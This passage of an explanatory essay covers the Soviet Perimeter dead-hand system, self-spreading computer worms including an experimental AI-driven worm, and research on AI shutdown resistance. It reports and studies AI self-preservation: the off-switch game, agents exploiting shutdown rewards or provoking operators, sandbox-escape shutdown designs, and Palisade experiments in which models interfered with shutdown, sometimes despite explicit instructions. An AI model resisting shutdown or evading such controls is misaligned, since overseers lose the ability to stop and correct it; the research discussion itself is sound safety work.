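Russia's written policy has moved towards firing earlier. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows Russia to use nuclear weapons when it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects this wording is partly meant to leave an attacker uncertain, because the geography that made waiting attractive to the Soviet Union has not changed.

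### The case for a machine that waits

The argument for Perimeter is that it gave leaders a reason not to fire. Thompson describes a Soviet leader who sees an attack on radar and has about ten minutes to respond before he dies. The attack may be real, or the radar may have picked up a flock of geese. If he believes that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait and find out. Thompson thinks this made the world safer overall. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes his Wired article, which reports the same explanation from Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, who said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads".

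False alarms were common enough for this to matter. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States because the software had misread difficult lighting. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger, because Petrov's superiors would at most have issued the preliminary command and waited for explosions.

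However, a system that makes it easier to wait also makes it easier to take the step before waiting. Podvig notes that the threshold for the preliminary command is "not prohibitively high", precisely because it does not launch anything. Suppose that leaders who have the system always wait. It then lowers the risk from a false alarm only if:

chance that leaders issue the command × chance of a wrongful launch afterwards < chance that they would otherwise have fired at once

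Suppose, using invented figures, that leaders without Perimeter would launch in one out of every 1,000 false alarms. With Perimeter, they never launch immediately, but they issue the preliminary command in one false alarm out of ten. Perimeter is then safer if fewer than one in 100 of those commands leads to a wrongful launch. That target is not demanding, so the argument for waiting is strong, provided that leaders trust the system enough to wait.

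Surikov told Hines that the Soviet position was basically to strike first, because leaders who understood their missiles and communications did not believe these could survive an attack and respond. Podvig's evidence suggests otherwise. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these would be enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. If so, leaders did not have to fire early to avoid losing everything, and Perimeter was one part of a wider plan that already allowed them to wait.

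### A secret deterrent

The Soviet Union never told the United States that Perimeter existed. Even George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it entered service, did not know about it, according to KPBS. The secrecy did not weaken Perimeter's effect on Soviet leaders, who knew about it. Perimeter was inexorable in Kahn's sense, but it could not persuade anyone who had not heard of it. An American president who believed that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent retaliation would have discovered the mistake only when the missiles were launched.

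Thompson attributes the secrecy to Soviet habit and to the risk that an enemy who knew how the system worked would have a better chance of disabling or tricking it. The 1985 document proposed instead that the Soviets switch on the automatic mode only in a crisis and tell the Americans when they did. This might have discouraged a surprise attack, but both countries would have gone through the crisis with fewer people able to correct a mistake.

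Secrecy also creates a danger unrelated to deterrence. American forces fighting a non-nuclear war might attack Soviet communications without knowing that the resulting silence met one of the conditions for a nuclear launch.

### When several readings have one cause

Requiring several readings to agree protects well only if their errors are independent, as with the two destruct chains on a rocket. If the same software reads every sensor, an error in it can make all the readings wrong at once, and adding another sensor doesn't help.

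The Soviet warning network had faults of this kind. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme to impress a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. The simulated Chinese missiles set off an alarm at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. Headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Several command centres displayed the same attack, but all were showing the output of one computer.

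Perimeter protects against this by requiring signs of actual explosions, such as ground tremors, which a training programme can't produce. But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether caused by accident or by terrorists, could trigger every sensor nearby and also cut communications with the General Staff. One event would then meet two conditions that appear to be separate. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, but the people at a reserve post could not ask them if communications were cut.

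This still leaves the preliminary command and, if the system is not automatic, the duty officers as safeguards. The preliminary command is a real barrier in peacetime but a weaker one in a crisis, because a false alarm may already have led to it. The system's designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target is impressive, but a launch that followed every rule for a mistaken reason would not count as unauthorised.

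### No way to call it back

Nuclear missiles on alert are not known to carry destruct charges like those on rockets at a launch range, probably because an enemy who obtained the destruct code could destroy the whole retaliatory strike in flight.

In terms of the stopping delay, all of the useful time comes before the launch order, even though the command rocket flies for 30 minutes. Missiles can take off as soon as its signal reaches them, so a general who regained contact halfway through the flight would be too late to stop those already in the air. The missile crews could not prevent a launch either, because the system bypasses them so that it still works after they are dead.

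### American proposals and promises

The United States solved the same problem mainly by spreading authority among more people. Blair reported that American commanders had traditionally been able to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's. During the Cold War the United States also kept a command post in the air around the clock and made sure Moscow knew about it.

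Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie see a pattern in the history of nuclear command, in which the need for speed makes automation attractive and the automated systems then fail. *Hitting the Books*, an extract from their book published by Engadget, includes Perimeter in this pattern. Perimeter fits only in part, because it let leaders wait longer before acting. A 2019 American proposal fits much better. Nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued on the website War on the Rocks that new Russian and Chinese missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system that detects an attack and directs the response according to decisions made beforehand.

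This would have moved the automatic step from after the first explosions to before them. It would have lost Perimeter's main advantage, since a system built to respond before the missiles land can't wait for proof that they are real. Critics also pointed out that an AI would have no real nuclear attacks to learn from. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said a month later that he wanted AI throughout the armed forces but not in nuclear command and control.

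Official policy has moved in line with Shanahan's position. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in Peru on 16 November 2024. An American defence law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Russia joined neither international statement, and neither included any means of inspection.

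These promises concern the decision to launch, but Podvig argued in September 2026 that the automation to worry about comes earlier. In Russia, it comes when officials assess the warning data and issue the preliminary command, and in the United States, when they assess the warning. Computers already do much of this work. A president who has a few minutes to accept or reject a computer's conclusion still meets the 2024 statement's standard of human control, even without time to check whether the conclusion is right.

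## Computer worms that their makers could not recall

Nobody can recall a missile that Perimeter has launched, but each missile lands only once. A computer worm copies itself from one machine to another, and every copy does the same. Unless its author programs it to stop, it keeps trying new addresses indefinitely. The author usually has no way to send commands to the copies, which run on computers belonging to thousands of other people, most of whom don't know their machines are infected.

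### The Morris worm and the one-in-seven rule

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet to show how weak its security was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the ruling in which the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, he meant the worm to go unnoticed and use very little computing time. Several copies on one computer would slow the computer down and reveal the worm, so the worm checked for an existing copy before copying itself and moved on if it found one.

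Morris saw that any administrator could easily exploit this check to keep the worm out, by setting a computer to answer "yes" falsely. To prevent this, he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes".

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of the worm tries one computer every ten minutes, and that every computer it reaches already has the worm. Without the one-in-seven exception, the number of copies would stay the same. With the exception, one attempt in seven adds a copy, so the total doubles every 70 minutes and would reach about 1,250 copies per machine after 12 hours if the machines could keep running. Doubling takes seven times as long as it would with no check at all, but the number of copies still has no limit.

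Shutting down a computer also ended any copy of the worm running on it. Computers at the time shut down every week or two, so Morris expected this to keep copies from piling up. But he badly underestimated how often machines would be reinfected, and many of them crashed or froze long before their next routine restart.

Shutting a machine down early did not help for long. According to *Tour of the Worm*, a chronology of the outbreak, a University of Utah administrator named Forys shut down an overloaded computer at 22:49. Neighbouring machines still had the worm, and by 23:21 reinfection had pushed the computer's load higher than before, although he was killing copies the whole time.

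Morris realised what was happening and contacted a friend at Harvard. At 00:34 Andy Sudduth of Harvard anonymously posted a warning to a mailing list, briefly explaining how the worm worked. The appeals court found that the message with instructions for killing the worm arrived too late because the network was clogged. An hour before Sudduth's post, Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center had advised administrators on the same list to turn off several network services, including the one that carries e-mail. This was reasonable advice for keeping the worm out, but administrators who followed it could no longer receive a remedy by e-mail.

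The common estimate that the worm infected 6,000 machines seems to come from two guesses, that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that a tenth of them were infected. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford writes more cautiously of "thousands of machines" and many days of disruption. The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

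### Slammer and the logistic curve

Administrators had hours to react to the Morris worm but almost no time to react to Slammer, which appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Their article *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines.

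Slammer picked addresses at random, so it wasted more and more attempts on machines that already had a copy. Doubling that levels off in this way follows an S-shaped curve, which mathematicians call logistic growth. For a worm that starts from one copy:

infected machines = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × 2^(−t ÷ T))

Here N is the number of vulnerable machines, t is the time since release and T is the initial doubling time. With N at 75,000 and T at 8.5 seconds, the formula gives:

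| Time since release | Infected machines | Share of all vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 | 0.2% |
| 1 minute 30 seconds | 1,500 | 2% |
| 2 minutes | 14,400 | 19% |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | 54,900 | 73% |
| 3 minutes | 72,700 | 97% |

The worm would have been barely noticeable after one minute, and by the three-minute mark almost no vulnerable machines would have been left to save. Even an impossibly good response that cleaned 99% of the infected machines at the two-minute mark, but left them unpatched, would have set the worm back by only one minute, to about 144 copies.

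The real Slammer followed the curve closely at first and then fell behind it, taking up to ten minutes to infect 90% of its targets. It sent copies so fast that it congested the networks it was using, and after about three minutes its total output rose little. The congestion also caused most of the damage, because the worm carried no destructive instructions. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals.

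Within an hour, many sites were filtering out Slammer's traffic. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. Code Red, a worm from July 2001, doubled every 37 minutes and infected more than 359,000 machines. By the same formula, it would take more than 11 hours to infect half of its targets, which is long enough for people to wake up, diagnose the problem and warn each other. With Slammer, the only useful action was to install the patch that Microsoft had released the previous year.

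### WannaCry's accidental off switch

WannaCry spread in May 2017, encrypting the files on each machine and demanding payment to restore them. Within days it hit hundreds of thousands of systems and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Most of the spread stopped after a researcher registered a web address he had found in its code.

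MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the researcher's own account, explains that WannaCry first tried to connect to a particular web address. If the connection failed, it encrypted the machine; otherwise, it exited. Nobody owned the address, so the connection always failed until MalwareTech bought it.

It is not certain why the check was there. One theory is that the makers wanted a kill switch in case the worm got out of hand. MalwareTech thinks it was a clumsy attempt to avoid being studied. Analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and some sandboxes answer every web request whether or not the address exists. A reply from an unregistered address would therefore be a sign of a sandbox, and the worm would quit before the analysts learned much. If so, registering the address made every connected computer look like a sandbox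 to the worm. This theory seems more likely, since it would be odd to give a program meant to make money a kill switch that anyone could operate by buying a web address.

The rescue depended less on luck than the story suggests. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers routinely register the addresses that malicious programs contact, so somebody was bound to register this one. The effect was lucky, because registering an address usually only lets researchers see which machines are infected, and MalwareTech did not know beforehand that his purchase would stop anything.

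The off switch was also fragile. WannaCry stopped only if it received a reply, so a company that blocked the suspicious address, or a computer with no route to the internet, got no protection. Somebody had to keep the address online, and files that the worm had already encrypted stayed encrypted. New versions soon appeared with different addresses, and a version with the check removed would have had no remote off switch. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) describes registering one of the new addresses on 15 May and receiving about one connection a second.

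### NotPetya

NotPetya spread later in 2017, and nobody is known to have found a comparable way to stop it remotely. Britain and the United States blamed Russia. According to Fortune (2018), the White House called it the most destructive cyberattack in history and part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. But the damage spread worldwide, and whoever released it had no evident way to confine it to one country.

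Estimates usually put the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. Guan and colleagues and Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) both give this figure, but both rely on Andy Greenberg's article in Wired, so they are not independent sources.

Recovery could be slow even for a rich company. The shipping firm Maersk needed a backup held at its office in Ghana to rebuild its network. Sending the data to England over the office's internet connection would have taken days, and none of the office's staff had a British visa. So one employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who carried it to London.

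WannaCry and NotPetya exploited the same flaw, and a patch had been available for months before either struck. WannaCry came first, so the danger of leaving the flaw unpatched was widely known by the time NotPetya arrived.

### How worms die out

A worm with no off switch shrinks when each copy produces, on average, fewer than one new copy before somebody removes it:

new copies per copy = machines reached per day × share still vulnerable × days before removal

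To use invented figures, if each copy of a worm reaches four machines a day, half of them vulnerable, and survives for three days, it produces 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 new copies. Filtering reduces the number of machines reached, patching reduces the share that are vulnerable, and cleaning reduces how long each copy survives. Halving any one of these leaves three new copies for each old one, so the number of copies keeps growing. Halving all three leaves 0.75, so the number falls.

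Defenders can beat a worm without finding every copy, but the decline is slow. If each generation is 0.75 times the size of the last, a population of 100,000 still has about 5,600 copies after ten generations. The last copies tend to sit on machines that nobody maintains, where they can survive for years. Cleaning a machine without patching it achieves little, as Forys found in Utah, because other infected machines can infect it again.

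Filtering works only if the worm's traffic can be separated from everyone else's. Slammer used a network port that few important services needed. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, if it had used the port that carries ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm did.

### Worms in software packages

Since September 2025, a family of worms called Shai-Hulud has spread through the packages of ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. An infected package steals a developer's publishing keys, and the worm uses them to publish infected versions of any other packages they give access to. Trent (2026) judges in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks went from novel to ordinary during 2026.

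A variant called ChainDrop struck npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, in August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) counts over 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* counts over 1,300. Muncaster's two billion figure is how many times people normally install the affected packages each month, so it indicates exposure rather than the number of infections.

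These worms depend on a registry whose operators can withdraw an infected release, whereas nobody could switch off Slammer. But withdrawing a release does not remove the copies that companies have already downloaded. *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that the security firm Sygnia has handled cases in which a company used its own infected packages internally, so restoring a rebuilt system could start the infection again. Old versions also reappear. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers found a known Shai-Hulud program in four new releases after a gap of 111 days.

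In October a version of the Shai-Hulud worm was hidden in a package called Tensorlake. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, describes a component that checks whether the stolen keys still work and deletes the user's files if somebody cancels them. Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, gives the same warning. This design is fail-deadly because defenders normally cancel the keys before cleaning the machine, which triggers the deletion. Cleaning first protects the files but leaves the thief with working keys in the meantime.

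### Worms that use AI models

Patching works against an ordinary worm because the worm can exploit only the flaws its author chose. Guan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto, built an experimental worm without that limit. It used an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine, and it ran the model on computers it had already taken over, so no AI company could cut off its access to the model.

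Researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or about 62%. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three flaws that became public only after its underlying model was trained. This makes slow patching more dangerous, and fixing one flaw no longer guarantees that the worm will stop.

The researchers had planted common weaknesses throughout the network, so the 62% does not predict how the worm would do against a well-maintained network. The worm also spread slowly, growing from one copy to about 21 in a week. It doubled about every day and a half, while Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that patching, isolating machines, dividing networks into separate sections and cancelling stolen credentials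 still block the paths it spreads along.

Anthropic's October 2026 tests of smaller models that copy themselves also suggest slow growth, with a doubling time of a few days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). One critic objected that the target machines in those tests required no password.

Some malicious programs instead consult commercial AI services, which gives the companies that run those services a chance to refuse. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes a program that can keep running if it loses access to one of its four chatbots, though it is not known to be a worm. The Toronto worm doesn't use an outside service, but its copies on weak devices rely on infected machines with powerful graphics processors to do their reasoning. If defenders could identify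 those machines, it would make sense to disconnect them first.

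## Why an AI agent might resist being switched off, and whether current models do

Unlike a computer worm, which spreads because its author programmed it to, an AI agent might keep itself running without being programmed to, because staying on helps it finish its task. Researchers first debated this using mathematics and have since tested real models. In a large test from October 2026, four of the seven models obeyed a shutdown request at least 98% of the time when they could check who had sent it, but none of the seven obeyed every time.

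### Why almost any goal favours staying on

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed in 2008 that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that this requires no survival instinct, only a task that the system can't finish once it is off. As Stuart Russell, a co-author, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

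Omohundro argues that giving a machine a task also gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Others have argued that a machine has no such reason unless somebody programs it to protect itself.

The claim applies only to systems that can foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) contrasts them with MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which has no information about its operators and no means of hindering them. Wiener's bottle factory also lacked both abilities, but an AI agent with web access, a command line and a description of its own situation may have them.

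### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the argument as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it would benefit the human. It can bypass the human and act at once, for example by disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, for a payoff of zero.

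Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that the human always decides correctly. The average results are:

act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

wait for the human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

A robot that aims to benefit the human therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. The human's veto prevents a loss of 20 points in one case out of five, which is worth 4 points on average. The paper proves more generally that if the human decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the robot gains information from the human's decision without giving anything up. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

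Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and that the human wrongly vetoes good actions one time in ten:

act at once: 10

wait for the human: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot now loses a point by waiting, because it already treats anything the human could tell it as known. If the human ever makes mistakes, a robot that is certain has a reason to bypass them.

Most real cases lie between these two. Let p be the robot's confidence that the action is good, and let the human decide wrongly one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad:

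act at once: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

wait for the human: 9p − 2(1 − p) = 11p − 2

Waiting is better as long as p is below 18/19, or about 95%. A robot that is 80% confident still gains from deferring to this fallible human, averaging 6.8 instead of 4. At 96% confidence, it does better by going ahead. The robot's choice depends on its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified, so a badly calibrated robot could bypass the human in exactly the cases where it is wrong.

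A machine is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot with a good model of what a person wants can serve that person better than one that obeys every instruction literally.

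The game proves that a capable machine need not have an incentive to disable its off switch, but not that any existing machine lacks one. The result depends on the robot aiming at the human's benefit and knowing that it may have misjudged what that is. The human's choice also has to carry information. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would never do better by waiting for their decision than by taking the better of its other two options, acting and switching itself off. And the human has to be the only source of information, because otherwise the robot might do best to disable the switch, find out more elsewhere and then decide.

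Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed specific forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. Tobias Wängberg and colleagues dropped those assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot that knows too little about what people want is not much use because it proposes poor actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

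The machine must also be uncertain whether its goal is right, not only how to achieve it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical case in which programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The machine would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to satisfy them.

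### Paying an agent to shut down

Another approach is to keep the agent's fixed objective and add a reward for shutting down when somebody presses a button. Soares and colleagues showed that the size of that reward is hard to choose.

Suppose that finishing the job is worth 100 points and that operators will press the button with probability 0.4. The agent can block the button or provoke the operators into pressing it. Either costs 10 points and always works. With these invented figures, the agent's average scores are:

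| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 150 | 120 | 90 | 140 |

If the reward is too low, the agent blocks the button. If it is too high, the agent gets itself shut down, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its operators. Only the middle row gives the result the designers want, and a change in the job's value can undo it. If the job unexpectedly becomes worth 130 points, leaving the button alone scores 118 and blocking it scores 120, so the agent blocks it.

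Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which automatically adjusts the agent's reward. On shutdown, the agent receives as many points as it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so it gains nothing by spending resources to make a press more or less likely.

Soares and colleagues found that an agent could exploit the adjustment. In their example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the agent receives 10 as compensation after tails as well. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after bad news, so that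 people would press the button for it.

The second fault is more practical. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It would not spend any extra time or resources to make those machines obey the shutdown button, because the compensation cancels any penalty it would incur if they failed to stop. The machines could therefore keep working after someone switched off the agent.

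Adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button doesn't solve the problem either, because they encourage the agent to search for methods that the penalties' definitions don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, instead of building a toaster that doesn't burn bread.

They also point out that "shut down" is hard to define. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once may endanger people nearby, but making the site safe may require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

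### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise a numerical score. Thornley proved three theorems that suggest the difficulty extends to agents in general. In these theorems, a "preference" is only a pattern in what the agent chooses, whether or not the agent has feelings.

According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers what happens when the shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause one. The theorem's conditions sound mild. For example, the agent must look at least one step ahead, prefer a better chance of a better outcome, and have consistent preferences, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It must also care about results and not about whether it interfered with the button.

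This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have one. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length.

Suppose this agent ranks a short run with 3 facts equal to a long run with 4. It must then prefer a long run with 5 facts to the short run with 3, and a short run with 4 facts to the long run with 4. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, at most 6 can be ties, so in at least 30 the agent prefers one run to the other and has a reason to interfere with the button.

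Interfering might still require the agent to give up more than it would gain. The Third Theorem addresses this by showing that any agent that sometimes gives up a little now for more later will, in some cases, also give up something now to control whether somebody presses the button later. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. This is awkward because patience also makes an agent useful for long projects.

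Designers can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Violating some of them would make the agent of little use, for example if it couldn't look even one step ahead. Training it to dislike touching the button seems more sensible, but Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm that the dislike was strong and general enough, because "manipulating the button" covers a great many actions and researchers can't yet predict or explain much of what AI systems do.

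### Remedies and objections

Thornley's own remedy is to drop the requirement that an agent can always compare two outcomes. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. This differs from a tie, where adding one fact to either option would make the agent prefer it. Here the agent has no preference between a short and a long run, however many facts either contains.

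Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 by training small agents to collect coins on a grid. An agent could lengthen its run by moving onto a particular square. The trained agents chose almost evenly between the possible lengths, and collected nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they got. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains and criticises this result.

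Thorstad objects that this reduces performance. In an invented example, an agent can collect one coin in a short run or nine in a long one. An ordinary agent collects nine, while one that picks the length at random averages five, and the gap widens as the long run becomes more valuable. A defender could reply that the operators should decide how long the agent runs and can grant the longer run themselves. But an agent that is neutral about length can still delay a shutdown, and in this game the trained agent does so about half the time.

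*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines preference gaps of this kind with uncertainty about what the human wants. On a non-Archimedean scale, no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another, so a designer could rank obedience above any quantity of finished work. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent that gives absolute priority to protecting its shutdown behaviour might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

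One proposed remedy is to make shutdown the agent's main goal, and useful work a second goal for when it can't shut itself down. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, develops this idea in a March 2026 paper, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. The agent runs inside two sandboxes, one within the other, with the off switch between them. The designers make the inner sandbox just weak enough that any dangerous ability would also let the agent escape it and reach the switch.

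For example, they could set up a web page that shuts the agent down when anyone visits it, and tell the agent about the page. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access would then visit the page and stop. The agent would be trying to trigger this safeguard, whereas ordinary monitoring has to catch a system that may be avoiding detection.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson made a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). The main objection, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that an agent that scores well by being off may cause trouble so that people switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson don't think this is very serious, because an agent with access to its own off button will simply push it. But a working agent normally wouldn't have that access, because with it the agent would switch itself off before doing anything useful.

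Conitzer raises other problems. The agent might build more AI systems to make sure it stays off. If it kept shutting itself down, its operators might strengthen the inner sandbox each time, until the agent could do real harm before it got out. Or the arrangement might work for years while people came to depend on the agent, until it found a way to shut down. The shutdown itself would then cause harm, as unplugging the computer running air traffic control would.

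He also doubts whether today's models would follow the plan. A language model trained to complete every objective might delay shutting down until it had finished the secondary task.

### The sceptics' case

That doubt also weakens Omohundro's argument. The argument begins with an agent that has a definite goal, but a language model's behaviour depends on its training, its developer's instructions and the user's latest message. It may have no single goal that lasts from one conversation to the next, and therefore no lasting reason to protect itself, although it may still act as if finishing the current task were its goal.

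The philosopher Thorstad adds that, for an agent that does have goals, staying on may help with each goal separately, but one of those goals may be to respect what people want. Whether the agent resists being switched off then depends on how much weight each goal has, which Omohundro's argument leaves open.

His dog, for example, prefers when left alone to eat whatever disgusting thing it has found in the street, but it drops the thing when he asks. Thornley's First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to stop. A request changes the situation because it is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes would rank ignoring a request below never having received one.

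Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about agents in situations that their training didn't cover. Krakovna and Kramár assume that training fixes the agent's rewards only for the situations it included, and that every set of rewards consistent with the training is equally likely. Suppose the agent can shut down or move to any of nine states in which it could stay indefinitely. Because these assumptions treat all ten options alike, shutting down is the best option under only about one in ten of the possible sets of rewards.

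Thorstad thinks the assumption is wrong. If it were right, someone who had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might well steal an albino snake because they had never seen one before. Trained models carry over much of what they learn to new cases, so a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests should usually honour an unfamiliar one.

Designers can use the theorems to decide which properties to check, but these criticisms show that the theorems don't predict what any particular model will do. Thorstad also asks only whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe, and a great deal of harm is possible short of that. An agent that keeps deleting the wrong files after being told to stop is a problem even if it would stop before causing such a catastrophe.

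### What happened when researchers interrupted a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI models, ran the best-known experiments. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would start a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

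Thorstad gives rates for the three most capable models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI. With no instruction about shutdown, they resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructions in the user's message changed this a great deal:

| Instruction in the user's message | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | – | – | 67% |
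| Allow it before "literally any other instruction" | – | – | 2% |

Schlatter and colleagues report that some models resisted shutdown up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to interfere. Models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives before the user types anything, than when it was in the user's message. This is worrying because the system prompt is the natural place for a permanent safety rule.

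Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that the models had simply misunderstood what people wanted. In the original experiment, a model was told to finish a task and then told about a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. Thorstad reports that when the DeepMind team told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that they were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more then.

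A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, repeated both versions of the test with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own tests. It resisted in none of the 100 runs with wording modelled on DeepMind's. This supports DeepMind's explanation, but with only 100 runs, the true rate of resistance under that wording could still be as high as about 3%.

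Palisade also tested strict, unambiguous instructions. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's conclusion that clarity reduces resistance but "often does not eliminate it", and its warning that models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. DeepMind's result is good evidence that these models were trying to finish a task and had no general drive to stay on. But that distinction is little help to an operator who needs to stop an agent. People write hurriedly in an emergency, and a shutdown instruction that depends on careful wording may fail.

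### Models that protect other models

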